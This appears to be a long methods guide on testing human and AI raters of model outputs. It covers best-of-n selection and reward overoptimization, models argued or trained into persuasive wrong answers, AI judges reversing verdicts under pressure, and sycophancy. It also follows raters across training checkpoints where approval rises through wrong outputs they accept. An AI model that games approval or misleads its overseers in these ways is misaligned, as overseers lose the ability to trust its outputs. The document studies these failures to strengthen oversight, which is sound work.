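A biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one. In other simulations by Shah and Li, taking the highest average of all the scores often came closer to the truth, for example in all nine settings where two candidates tied for best. But in a rater test the bias tends to grow with n, so it would distort the curve that testers want to measure.

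Fresh ratings must also be independent. When Shah and Li gave the noise in a candidate's scores a correlation of 0.4, the rotating method's estimates were 0.135 too high on average, for true means between 0 and 1. Separate raters, or separate conversations with an AI judge, reduce this risk. An AI judge that always gives the same text the same score shows no shrinkage, because it repeats its errors exactly. The winner's high score is then a real result for that judge and prompt, and testers need a different judge to find out whether the error is more general.

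Collecting more ratings per output or sampling more outputs can increase selection pressure. With a correlation of 0.6, selecting from 16 outputs on the average of two ratings each, instead of one, would raise the fresh advantage from 1.06 to about 1.18. Using the same total number of ratings on 32 outputs, with one rating each, would raise it to about 1.24.

### Getting every value of n from one pool

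Drawing one random subset for each n wastes information, since the same 16 outputs contain 1,820 possible subsets of four. Testers can average over all of them without listing any. They sort the N outputs for a question by ascending selecting score, so that rank N is the highest. The expected result of best-of-k is then

Σ (from i = k to N) of [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)] × (result at rank i)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains each weight as the chance that the output at that rank is the best in a random subset of k. The output at rank i is the best only if the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 outputs below it. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the estimate is unbiased when the result is the score itself. The result can also differ from the score used for sorting. Gao and colleagues, who credit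 the method to Nakano and colleagues, sorted outputs by a small reward model's scores and averaged the large model's scores of the same outputs.

Suppose N = 4 and the correctness of the outputs, in ascending order of score, is 1, 0, 1, 0.

| Rank | Correct | Weight, k = 1 | Weight, k = 2 | Weight, k = 3 | Weight, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
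| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Expected accuracy | | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |

Going from one output to the better-scoring of two lowers the accuracy from 1/2 to 1/3, because the selector's favorite is wrong.

For d′ or the type-2 AUROC, testers apply the weights to the table of verdicts and confidence ratings before computing the measure. This requires a fresh judgment of every output in the pool, not just of the winners. That is easy with an AI judge, but three fresh human ratings of all 960 outputs would take 2,880 ratings instead of 540, so human studies will usually use the method only for the gold labels, which they already have. Estimates near k = N are also noisy, because only the top output counts at k = N. A pool several times larger than the largest n reduces this noise.

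When scores tie, a sorting program usually leaves the outputs in their original order, which arbitrarily favors some positions. Shah and Li average the weights within each group of ties, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random. If the top two outputs in the example tied, each would get a weight of (2/6 + 3/6)/2 = 5/12 at k = 2, and the expected accuracy would be 5/12 instead of 1/3.

When many outputs tie, n also overstates the selection pressure. Suppose raters score outputs on a five-point scale and give 40% of them the top score. Four samples will include at least one of these outputs 87% of the time, so increasing n to 16 can raise the average winning score only slightly. Testers should use a finer scale for selection and report the average winning score at each n.

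The subsets averaged in the estimate all come from the same questions, no matter how many subsets are used. Shah and Li therefore compute one result per question and base the interval on how these results vary. A bootstrap should likewise resample each question together with its whole pool.

### When correctness changes with n

If testers select from correct and wrong outputs together, the share of correct ones changes with n, which can hide that a rater is accepting wrong outputs more often. Suppose a rater accepts 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones at n = 1, when half of the outputs are correct. Her accuracy is 70%. At n = 16 she accepts 95% of correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones, but now 80% of the outputs are correct. Her accuracy rises to 82% only because the mix has changed, and reweighting to an even mix brings it down to 62.5%.

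Testers should therefore plot the share of correct outputs next to the rater measures, and reweight both accuracy and the overall type-2 AUROC. The type-2 AUROC for acceptances alone doesn't need reweighting, because it compares accepted correct outputs with accepted wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each.

Reweighting does not solve a second problem, which is that selection changes which questions the wrong outputs come from. On questions that the policy usually answers correctly, a good selector leaves almost no wrong outputs, so the wrong outputs at n = 16 come mostly from hard questions. Raters may accept more of them because the questions are hard rather than because selection made the answers more convincing. Selecting the best correct and the best wrong output separately, as the previous section described, keeps the questions the same at every level, but it can take many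 samples. If a policy answers a question correctly 80% of the time, testers need about 80 outputs to collect 16 wrong ones.

### How much pressure n applies

Training has no n, so researchers who want to compare it with selection often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy. For each output, they take the logarithm of its probability after optimization divided by its probability before. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the optimized policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

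log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives about 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 1.84 at n = 16. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples in which the true divergence levels off below it. If a policy already gives its most appealing answer half the time, selection can at most double that answer's probability, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

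In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the large reward model's score rose with selection and then fell. It followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence, and this curve peaks at d = α/(2β). They fitted the curve to data up to n = 1,000 and successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats. A test that stops at n = 16 covers d only up to 1.35, so a flat curve over that range doesn't rule out a decline under heavier selection.

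The amount of data used to train the stand-in also limits how much selection can improve the outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes a simplified model where the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. It shows that the possible gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, in which a large reward model again took the place of people. Once the data is the limit, a larger n raises the stand-in's score without making the outputs better by the raters' standards.

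Selection and training can affect approval differently at equal divergence from the original policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n to reach the same effect. Best-of-n stays close to the original policy, while each training step builds on the last. Some changes also add a lot of divergence without affecting approval, as training might if it made a policy open every answer with the same harmless greeting. A small, well-aimed change can raise approval a lot. Training can also make an output common that the original policy would produce only once in 10,000 tries, whereas a set of 16 samples from that policy would include it less than 0.2% of the time.

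Gao and colleagues found that selection and training looked more alike when they plotted the large model's score against the small model's. Even then, training started with a larger gap between the two scores, and the large model's score peaked higher under training. Testers who compare selection with training checkpoints should therefore report how much approval each gets from the same fresh raters, as well as any divergence.

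### Advisers and debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used best-of-n to make AI models more persuasive. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story that they could not read. In "consultancy", one adviser with access to the story argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong in half of the cases. In debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers. The models could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotes were genuine. The researchers sampled each argument N times and had another model pick the one most likely to persuade the judge.

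With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, a larger N made the single adviser more persuasive, especially when it argued for the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy fell. In debate, selection helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, so accuracy rose. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so selection has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. In a debate, the opponent can point out what those arguments omit.

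The human judges saw the strongest setting, best-of-16.

| What the judge saw | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The human judges stated their confidence on a scale from 5% to 95%. They had better Brier scores in debate than with a single adviser, and in debate they tended to be underconfident. Their confidence was also useful for filtering out wrong judgments. When they read a finished debate, 65% of their judgments had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. At every confidence threshold, the judgments that passed were more accurate in debate than with an adviser. The AI judge was overconfident in both settings, and with an adviser even its most confident judgments were not very accurate.

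These results don't show how human confidence changes with n, because the main human test used only n = 16. Earlier rounds used smaller values, but they also changed the prompts, the models and the length of the arguments. The researchers also report no type-2 AUROC, and a Brier score can't replace it. It also matters that the judges couldn't read the story. In 74% of the wrong judgments with an adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence from the adviser. A reviewer with the passage could have looked up that evidence.

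The study also shows why it matters where the selecting score comes from and how outputs are sampled. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy less when a model other than the judge selected the arguments. Two weaker debaters that AI judges had rated far apart gave very similar results with human judges, so a ranking by AI judges may not match what persuades people. GPT-4-Turbo did no better with best-of-32 than with best-of-16, but the researchers had also raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0, which makes outputs more varied, so either change may explain the lack of a gain.

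### Judges that agree on average but select badly

Picking the best answer to a prompt is harder than agreeing with people on average. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider adequate. But choosing the top-scoring answer for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

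The correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts. Both the judge and the reference gave higher scores to all the answers for some prompts, which does not help choose among answers to the same prompt. Once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. Recalibrating the scores with a rising curve improved the overall correlation by about 23% but did not improve selection.

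Having the judge compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs, though 500 of these were easy. But in a stricter test that used four answers and counted all the compute used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. The share also varied widely by judge model, from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2 among five judges tested on a smaller sample.

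Most of these answers came from different models or different system prompts, whereas best-of-n usually samples from a single policy. In a pilot with answers from one policy, the overall correlation was 0.70, but selection captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The pilot had 24 prompts, so this figure is very uncertain.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) examines AI judges of research agents, which search for sources and write reports. The researchers took a sound run by an agent and planted a single flaw in a copy. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher, so a tie counted as a failure. When judges scored whole runs or reports, the best of them succeeded in fewer than 55% of cases. Success dropped further when the original had to beat between four and seven flawed copies at once. The drop was largest when judges had to assess the agent's steps as well as its report. Some of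 this drop is arithmetic, because a random choice is right half the time with two candidates but only 13% to 20% of the time with five to eight. Success on pairs therefore overstates how well a judge will select from a larger set, though the drop doesn't prove that judges get worse when they see more candidates.

Both studies measure how well judges find good outputs. In a rater test, the stand-in has to find outputs that the tested raters approve of, which may be easier or harder. Testers can check how well it does this before the main test by having a few raters score several natural outputs per question, then correlating their scores with the stand-in's after subtracting each question's average. If that correlation were 0.27, the stand-in's best of 16 would be expected to score about 0.48 standard deviations above average on a fresh rating, less than the 0.56 expected from a perfectly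 matched selector with two samples.

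## Testing raters with persuasive wrong answers

Best-of-n selection can only choose among outputs that a policy produces. If none of the wrong ones is convincing, raters may do well without seeing an output that could mislead them. To search harder, testers can have a person or a model argue as well as possible for an answer known to be wrong. This shows whether raters will confidently accept some wrong outputs and how much effort it takes to find them, but not how often raters will meet such outputs in their work.

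### Running the search

1. Choose questions with reliable gold labels, and pick one correct and one wrong answer to each.
2. Fix the number of attempts per answer. Also define success in advance, for example as at least half of the fresh raters accepting a wrong answer with confidence above the overseers' threshold.
3. Have a writer, who may be a person or a model, make that many attempts to argue for each answer, including the correct ones.
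4. Get verdicts on the attempts from a first group of raters or an AI stand-in. The writer may use these to improve later attempts.
5. Keep the most convincing argument for each answer and allow no more changes.
6. Show the final arguments to fresh raters and collect their verdicts and confidence. Each rater sees only one version of each question.

The idea of freezing the judge while continuing to search for messages that fool it comes from Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained one neural network, the verifier, to answer yes-or-no questions correctly, while training a more powerful one, the prover, to make the verifier answer "yes" regardless of the truth. High accuracy during training could be misleading, because the verifier might have learned to rely on an accidental feature of the prover's messages that went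 with the right answer. A more capable prover might also succeed where this one had failed. So they froze the verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further and by using an optimizer to adjust the messages directly to maximize the verifier's probability of answering "yes".

One task used small red and blue images that each contained a plus sign. The verifier had to identify its color but could look at only part of the image, and the prover's message suggested where to look. The frozen verifier rejected every false case from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimized messages. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, rejected none. Both accepted every true case. (The paper's tables call the rejection figures precision, but a verifier that accepts every true case can't have zero precision. The captions call them specificity, which fits.)

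Anil and colleagues caution that false proofs may still exist but be hard to find. Their networks were also small, and researchers can't freeze a person or optimize a text against her in the same way. The nearest equivalent is to use fresh raters who get no feedback. A later study played a version of the game with human raters.

### Who writes the wrong answers

The cheapest way to get persuasive arguments for wrong answers is to tell a language model which answer to defend. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model produced 82 persuasive arguments for each of 180 answers, some correct and some wrong. A model can write these quickly, but it may persuade poorly or resist instructions to mislead. If the raters aren't misled, testers can't easily tell whether the raters are good or the arguments are weak.

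Training a model to convince a fixed judge is a more thorough way to search for persuasive wrong answers, because each update builds on what worked before. It requires many thousands of verdicts, so the judge will almost always be an AI. The model may learn to write answers that exploit a quirk of that judge and would not fool anyone else, so a test of human raters still needs verdicts from people.

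Human writers know what other people find plausible, but they are slow and vary in skill and effort. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people were paid a bonus when their partner chose the answer they were arguing for, but they still wrote only about 14 words per chat, compared with 70 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results show what people achieve with brief effort, and a careful writer with an hour per question might do much better.

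Testers can also plant a flaw in a correct output, as *Time to REFLECT* did to test AI judges. The original then serves as a control with almost the same length, style and polish. The testers also know where the flaw is, which helps them find out why raters missed it. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes a policy makes on its own, and some changes meant to add a flaw leave the output correct.

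| Source | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model assigned the wrong answer | Many questions at low cost | Resistance may only mean that the writer was weak |
| Model trained against a fixed judge | A thorough search against an AI judge | It may exploit quirks of that judge |
| Human writers | Topics where people know what others will believe | Slow, with uneven effort |
| Flaws planted in correct work | Finding out what raters overlook | The flaws may be unlike real ones |

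### Controls

The same writer must put equal effort into the correct and wrong answers, with the same number of attempts, length limit and method of choosing the final version. A rater might accept 80% of plain outputs and 10% of polished ones, whether they are right or wrong. If only the wrong answers come with polished arguments, he has a hit rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 10%, and a d′ of about 2.1, which is excellent. If the correct answers are equally polished, both rates are 10% and his d′ is zero.

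Raters should also judge the same answers without an argument. If they accept a wrong answer 60% of the time with an argument, the argument may have misled them, or the question may be so hard that they would have accepted the bare answer just as often. Testers can also replace the argument with filler text that sounds like an explanation but would fit any answer, or with an explanation taken from a different question. These controls help separate the effect of the argument's content from the effect of seeing more text.

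Every answer labeled wrong must be wrong, because a search for persuasive wrong answers also finds correct answers that were mislabeled. Suppose 10 of 200 answers labeled wrong are correct. If raters confidently accept 9 of those 10 and 19 of the other 190, the testers will count 28 successes, nearly a third of which are label errors. When four people checked a sample of the questions used by Cai and colleagues, a majority confirmed the gold answer for 55 of 59. Experts should therefore check every supposedly wrong answer and its argument before the test, because an argument can introduce an interpretation that makes the answer defensible.

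Testers should record every attempt, including discarded drafts and abandoned questions. One success in 5 tries suggests that misleading outputs are fairly common for that writer, while one success in 500 is compatible with a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, five tries would produce a success only about 1% of the time. If 500 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.6%. This limit applies only to that writer and those instructions, and it doesn't hold when attempts build on one another, because they aren't independent.

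### Average rate and worst case

The average false positive rate doesn't show how many questions have at least one wrong output that raters confidently accept. Suppose a writer produces ten wrong outputs for each of ten questions, and raters confidently accept 10 of the 100. The rate is 10% whether those 10 outputs all answer the same question or each answer a different one.

| Where the 10 acceptances fall | Average rate | Questions with at least one |
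|---|---|---|
| All on one question | 10% | 10% |
| One on each question | 10% | 100% |

In the first case, the raters have a blind spot on one topic, and an overseer could send questions on that topic to an expert. In the second, anyone with ten tries can get a wrong output past the raters on any question. An overseer who sees one output per question needs the average rate, weighted to match the policy's real outputs. If users can resubmit until something passes, the overseer instead needs the share of questions on which at least one wrong output gets past the raters.

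That share rises with the number of attempts, so it means little without them. If a question has N wrong outputs and raters confidently accept m of them, the chance that a random k of the N include at least one of the m is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

For k = 5, averaging this over the ten questions gives 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. Testers can plot the average against k, much like the best-of-n curve.

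Rater error can inflate the share. If careless raters confidently accept any given wrong output 5% of the time, 20 attempts per question will produce at least one "success" on about 64% of questions. As with best-of-n, a success should count only after fresh raters confirm it.

### Consent, debriefing and correction

Human raters in this test may end up believing false claims. An ethics board should review the design, and raters should be told before they agree to take part that some outputs are wrong and may be convincing. Liu and colleagues told participants that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Raters should get the same warning for natural and optimized items, and the results then apply to raters who have been warned.

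After the test, raters should see each question again with the correct answer and a short explanation of what was wrong with the argument. Telling them only that "some items were false" leaves them to guess which. The correction has to wait until they finish, because earlier feedback would change how they judge later items. If the test runs for weeks, testers can divide it into sessions and give each rater the corrections after her last session. Testers can also repeat a few questions after the corrections to check that they worked, since people do not always give up a false belief after a correction.

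It is safer to avoid the problem where possible. A false belief about a character in a short story does little harm, but one about a drug dose could do a lot, so medical, financial and legal claims call for experts or AI judges. Raters should be free to withdraw their data once they know how the test worked. They also shouldn't lose money because the testers misled them, so if there is a bonus for accuracy, testers can make up the difference at the end. Published reports can give the design, the number of attempts and the success rates without printing the most effective arguments.

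### Quiz takers with truthful and deceptive partners

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions about trivia, illusions and forecasts, with a reward for correct answers. Some participants worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. A follow-up used DeepSeek V3, a partly different set of questions and its own group of participants working alone.

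The last column below is a rough calculation from the group averages. Choosing the persuader's answer counts as accepting it, so the hit rate comes from the questions with truthful persuasion and the false positive rate from those with deceptive persuasion.

| Partner | Accuracy, truthful persuasion | Accuracy, deceptive persuasion | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 |
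| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 |
| None (follow-up) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek V3 (follow-up) | 83.6% | 57.8% | 1.17 |

Claude raised people's accuracy when it argued for the right answer and lowered it when it argued for the wrong one. Across both kinds of question, its partners were right about 69% of the time, almost the same as people working alone. They became more willing to accept whichever answer Claude argued for, with no clear loss in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A test that used only deceptive persuasion would have made them look much less able than they were. DeepSeek's partners did lose some discrimination by this calculation. The estimates are crude, though, and the paper's figures for how often people followed the persuader would put d′ with Claude at about 1.3.

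The quiz takers rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, but the study's five preregistered questions concern answers and earnings. An exploratory analysis used the ratings to find people who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After such an experience, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop with human persuaders. This shows how people came to distrust Claude, but not whether they were more confident when right. Anyone with the raw data could check that by computing a type-2 AUROC for each condition.

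Claude's deceptive persuasion also became less effective as the quiz went on. The share of people who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or 14 points from the first question to the tenth. When Claude argued for the right answer, the decline was much smaller and not statistically significant. A test with dozens of persuasive wrong answers therefore partly measures how fast raters learn to distrust them. Testers should report results by position in the sequence, and look at the first few items separately if the real reviewers would rarely see such outputs.

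### Plausible explanations and AI judges

Cai and colleagues ran most of the controls described above on 14 AI judges that can read images. The 180 main questions were about medical images, charts, and pictures that AI models often misdescribe. One model answered them and got 84 right and 96 wrong. The judges then saw each answer with the image and rated it on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The answer stayed the same while the text beside it changed.

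| Text shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |
| Filler that fits any answer | 74.9% | 54.5% |
| Explanation from another question | 46.0% | 25.5% |

Explanations that supported the answer made judges accept more of both kinds of answer. On average, the criterion moved toward acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, while d′ changed by less than 0.1 and its intervals included zero. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed the shift. The filler had little effect, which suggests that the judges were responding to the explanations' claims about the answer.

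The effect of explanations varied widely between judges. Open-source judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points when they saw an explanation, but two of the six commercial judges rejected more wrong answers. The increase was 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 to 11 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, depending on the type of explanation. The judges were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones even without explanations. Their average acceptance rates imply a d′ of only about 0.5, which left little room for explanations to make their discrimination worse. Knowing the answer protected the judges only partly. On 70 easier questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time themselves, they rejected 77% of wrong answers after reading a persuasive argument, compared with 84% without one.

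The four-point scale gives some information about confidence. Without an explanation, the judges called 32.7% of the wrong answers "definitely correct". With a plain justification, this rose to 41.2%, so an overseer who trusted the most confident acceptances would let through more wrong answers. Of the wrong answers the judges had called "definitely incorrect", they accepted 36% to 39% once they saw a supporting explanation, compared with 10% for filler. A type-2 AUROC can't be computed from the paper's table of four-level ratings alone, because it also needs ratings of correct answers and the table covers only wrong ones.

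The deliberate search added surprisingly little. Three AI raters scored each type of argument for persuasive rhetoric, and the scores didn't correlate with how much the arguments misled the judges. The judges also agreed poorly about which types worked best, so an argument chosen because it convinced one judge may not work especially well on another. But the 70.1% in the table is an average over 82 arguments per answer, so it doesn't show how many questions had at least one argument that would have succeeded, which is what matters to an overseer whose users can keep trying.

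### Judges under repeated challenge

If someone can challenge a judge's verdict, as in an automated appeal, testers also need to know whether the judge will keep it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine AI judges on tasks such as recognizing unsafe or toxic text. After each verdict, the researchers challenged the judge for up to ten turns, using either a fixed script or another model that adapted its arguments to the conversation. Asking again with trivial changes reversed only 2% to 9% of verdicts. The most effective script claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict. Averaged over the nine judges, it reversed 19% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the task, and the adaptive model reversed 62% to 91%.

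These results suggest caution in using repeated runs to measure confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts when asked again, the lowest rate of any judge, but changed 44% under sustained pressure. Agreement among different judges better predicted which verdicts would change. The size of the initial majority among the nine judges had an average correlation of 0.59 with stability under pressure, compared with 0.42 for one judge's agreement with itself.

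On the tasks with gold labels, most reversals made the verdict worse. The share that moved away from the label was 56% to 63% under scripted challenges and 70% under the adaptive persuader. But a judge that is usually right has more right verdicts than wrong ones to reverse. If 70% of its initial verdicts are right and it reverses right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, 70% of its reversals will be harmful. Testers should therefore compare the reversal rates of right and wrong verdicts to find out whether the judge holds on to the right ones better. They could also treat the number of turns a judge keeps a verdict as a measure of confidence and compute a type-2 AUROC from it.

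*Jagged Judges* used items selected for difficulty. On an ordinary sample for one task, reversal rates under scripted challenges were 5 to 13 points lower, but the adaptive persuader did about as well (70.3% against 69.7%). The paper includes no human raters for comparison. Its results also don't apply directly to a judge that gives one verdict and never hears a reply, because that judge doesn't face this kind of pressure.

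### From deliberate deception to ordinary training

These tests may not predict what raters will face from a policy trained in the usual way, and Wen and colleagues warn against assuming that they do. An instructed writer starts with a wrong answer and looks for the best case for it, whereas a policy in training starts with a question and receives the same reward for a correct output as for a wrong one that the rater accepts. The policy's mistakes may therefore occur on quite different questions from those the testers chose, so an instructed writer's success rate is a poor estimate of how often a trained policy will mislead raters.

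The estimate could also be too low. Thousands of training steps may produce patterns that no instructed writer would try, so raters who resist deliberate persuasion may still be misled by a trained policy.

Ordinary explanations misled the judges in Cai and colleagues' study about as much as deliberate persuasion did, which is the best evidence for a connection. Evidently, a writer can mislead judges without trying to. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that echoed a user's mistaken belief to a correct one. Training that rewards these preferences can make such answers more common even if nobody asks for them.

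This evidence does not fully support the inference, because it shows that ordinary text can mislead a judge but not that training makes text more misleading. The plain justifications were not entirely ordinary, since they came from a model told to explain a given answer. The reasoning written along with the answer is closer to what a policy normally produces, and it misled the judges just as much. But Cai and colleagues did not train the writing model against these judges, so they compared answers with and without explanations rather than outputs from earlier and later in training.

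A confirmed success in the deliberate search should therefore count as proof that a weakness exists, but not as evidence of how often it matters in real use. Testers can give the same raters outputs from both instructed models and trained policies, then check whether the raters who do worst on one set also do worst on the other. Susceptibility seems to be partly a stable trait of a judge. When Cai and colleagues had a second model write the explanations, the judges most affected by the first model's explanations tended to be the most affected by the second's, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On a new set of images and questions, the correlation was 0.77. However, all of these explanations came from instructed models, and the ranking could be different with outputs from a policy's training checkpoints.

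## Following the same raters across training checkpoints

In a checkpoint test, the same raters judge outputs that the policy produced at several points in training, rather than outputs from a writer told to mislead. If the raters' confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones less well at later checkpoints, training has made that confidence less useful. This test is the closest to what overseers face when they review a model trained on approval. It is usually the most expensive, since someone has to train the model first.

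### Running the test

1. Choose questions with reliable gold labels, and keep them out of the policy's training data.
2. Decide in advance which checkpoints to use, including one from before training starts.
3. Sample outputs for every question from every checkpoint, with the same prompt, sampling settings and length limit.
4. Give every output a gold label.
5. Mix the outputs from all checkpoints in random order, hide which checkpoint each came from, and collect verdicts and confidence in a single round of rating. Each rater sees each question once.
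6. For each checkpoint, compute the share of outputs that raters approve, the share that are correct, the hit rate, the false positive rate and the type-2 AUROC. Plot them all against training steps.

A policy can change quickly at the start of training and slowly later, so checkpoints at doubling intervals (for example, steps 0, 100, 200, 400 and 800) are often more informative than evenly spaced ones. If testers rate many checkpoints and report only the one with the largest fall in sensitivity, part of that fall will be due to chance.

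The checkpoint from before training supplies natural items only if the model has not already been trained for approval. Most chat models go through RLHF before release, so a test that starts from one of them measures the effect of further training. Raters' confidence may already be a poor guide to their accuracy at the first checkpoint.

Testers should wait until training ends before having raters judge the checkpoints, even though training can take days or weeks. Judging each checkpoint as soon as it is ready would mix the effect of training with the effects of practice and tiredness.

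With 200 questions, four checkpoints and three verdicts per output, the test would require 2,400 verdicts. At three minutes each, they would take 120 hours, or five hours for each of 24 raters. Each rater would judge 100 of the questions, 25 at each checkpoint. The 600 verdicts per checkpoint are fewer than the roughly 950 independent ones needed to estimate a fall in type-2 AUROC to within 0.05, so the test could detect only a large fall.

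The bootstrap described earlier accounts for variation from sampling raters and questions, but not for variation between training runs. Two runs with the same reward may produce policies that win approval in different ways. Testers should repeat the training with different random seeds if they can, and otherwise limit their conclusions to the policy they trained.

### Reading the curves together

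Approval can rise because the outputs are better or because raters accept more wrong ones. If a is the share of outputs that are correct, H the hit rate and F the false positive rate, then

approval = aH + (1 − a)F

Here is an invented example, with the type-2 AUROC reweighted to an even mix of correct and wrong outputs.

| Training steps | Correct | Hit rate | False positive rate | Approval | Type-2 AUROC |
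|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 75% | 30% | 48% | 0.66 |
| 200 | 50% | 78% | 32% | 55% | 0.66 |
| 400 | 52% | 80% | 45% | 63% | 0.60 |
| 800 | 50% | 82% | 62% | 72% | 0.52 |

In the first 200 steps, approval rises mostly because more of the outputs are correct. From step 200 to step 800, approval rises by another 17 points, but the share of correct outputs is the same at step 800 as at step 200. Fifteen of those points come from wrong outputs that raters now accept, so a developer who tracked only approval would still see steady progress. Over the same steps, raters' confidence becomes nearly useless for finding mistakes.

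The developer might decide to stop training at step 200, once new questions have confirmed that checkpoint's results.

### Questions that both checkpoints get wrong

Training, like best-of-n selection, can leave mistakes mostly on harder questions, which raises the false positive rate even if the wrong outputs are no more convincing. Testers can control for this by comparing two checkpoints only on questions that both get wrong.

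Suppose the first checkpoint gets 30 easy questions and 30 hard ones wrong. Raters accept 20% of its wrong outputs on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, or 40% overall. The last checkpoint gets only 6 of those easy questions wrong but still gets all 30 hard ones wrong, and it makes no new mistakes. The table shows what testers would find in three cases.

| Effect of training on wrong outputs | False positive rate, all errors | False positive rate, errors in common | True rise on an even mix of easy and hard |
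|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% to 53% | 53% to 53% | 0 points |
| Acceptance on easy questions rises to 50% | 40% to 58% | 53% to 58% | 15 points |
| Acceptance on hard questions rises to 80% | 40% to 70% | 53% to 70% | 10 points |

In the first case, using all errors produces a false rise of 13 points, and the matched comparison correctly shows none. But five sixths of the matched questions are hard, so the result mostly describes hard questions. The matched comparison understates the rise in the second case (5 points instead of 15) and overstates it in the third (17 instead of 10). The matched rates are also too high to estimate how often raters accepted the first checkpoint's mistakes.

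The comparison leaves out questions that only the later checkpoint gets wrong. These may include the most worrying ones, where training has replaced a correct answer with a more appealing wrong one. Testers should report them separately.

Sampling several outputs per question reduces the bias. If the last checkpoint answers a question correctly 80% of the time, a single sample is wrong 20% of the time, but five samples include at least one wrong output 67% of the time. Testers can then also match many of the easier questions, and weight them to represent the mix they care about.

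The type-2 AUROC also requires correct outputs, which testers can match in the same way by using questions that both checkpoints get right. With several checkpoints, testers can either use only the questions on which all the checkpoints agree or compare each later checkpoint with the first. The second method keeps more questions, but the first checkpoint's score will differ from one comparison to the next.

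### A control policy trained on gold labels

Reinforcement learning can change how a policy writes, whatever the reward. Outputs may get longer or settle into one format, and raters may find them harder to judge for that reason alone. Comparing outputs from before and after training therefore can't show that rewarding approval made them harder to judge.

To estimate how much of a rise in the false positive rate is due to rewarding approval, testers can train a control policy from the same starting point, on the same questions and with the same algorithm, but reward it for matching the gold label. Suppose the rate rises from 30% to 50% for the policy trained on approval and from 30% to 36% for the control. About 14 of the 20 points are then due to the choice of reward.

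The control will usually make fewer mistakes, and make them on harder questions, so the fairest comparison uses questions that the starting policy and both trained policies get wrong. Equal training steps don't guarantee that the two trained policies have diverged equally from the starting policy, so testers should report each policy's divergence. A gold reward doesn't ensure that the control's outputs are easy to judge, because the reward doesn't measure clarity.

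### Solutions trained for a weak checker

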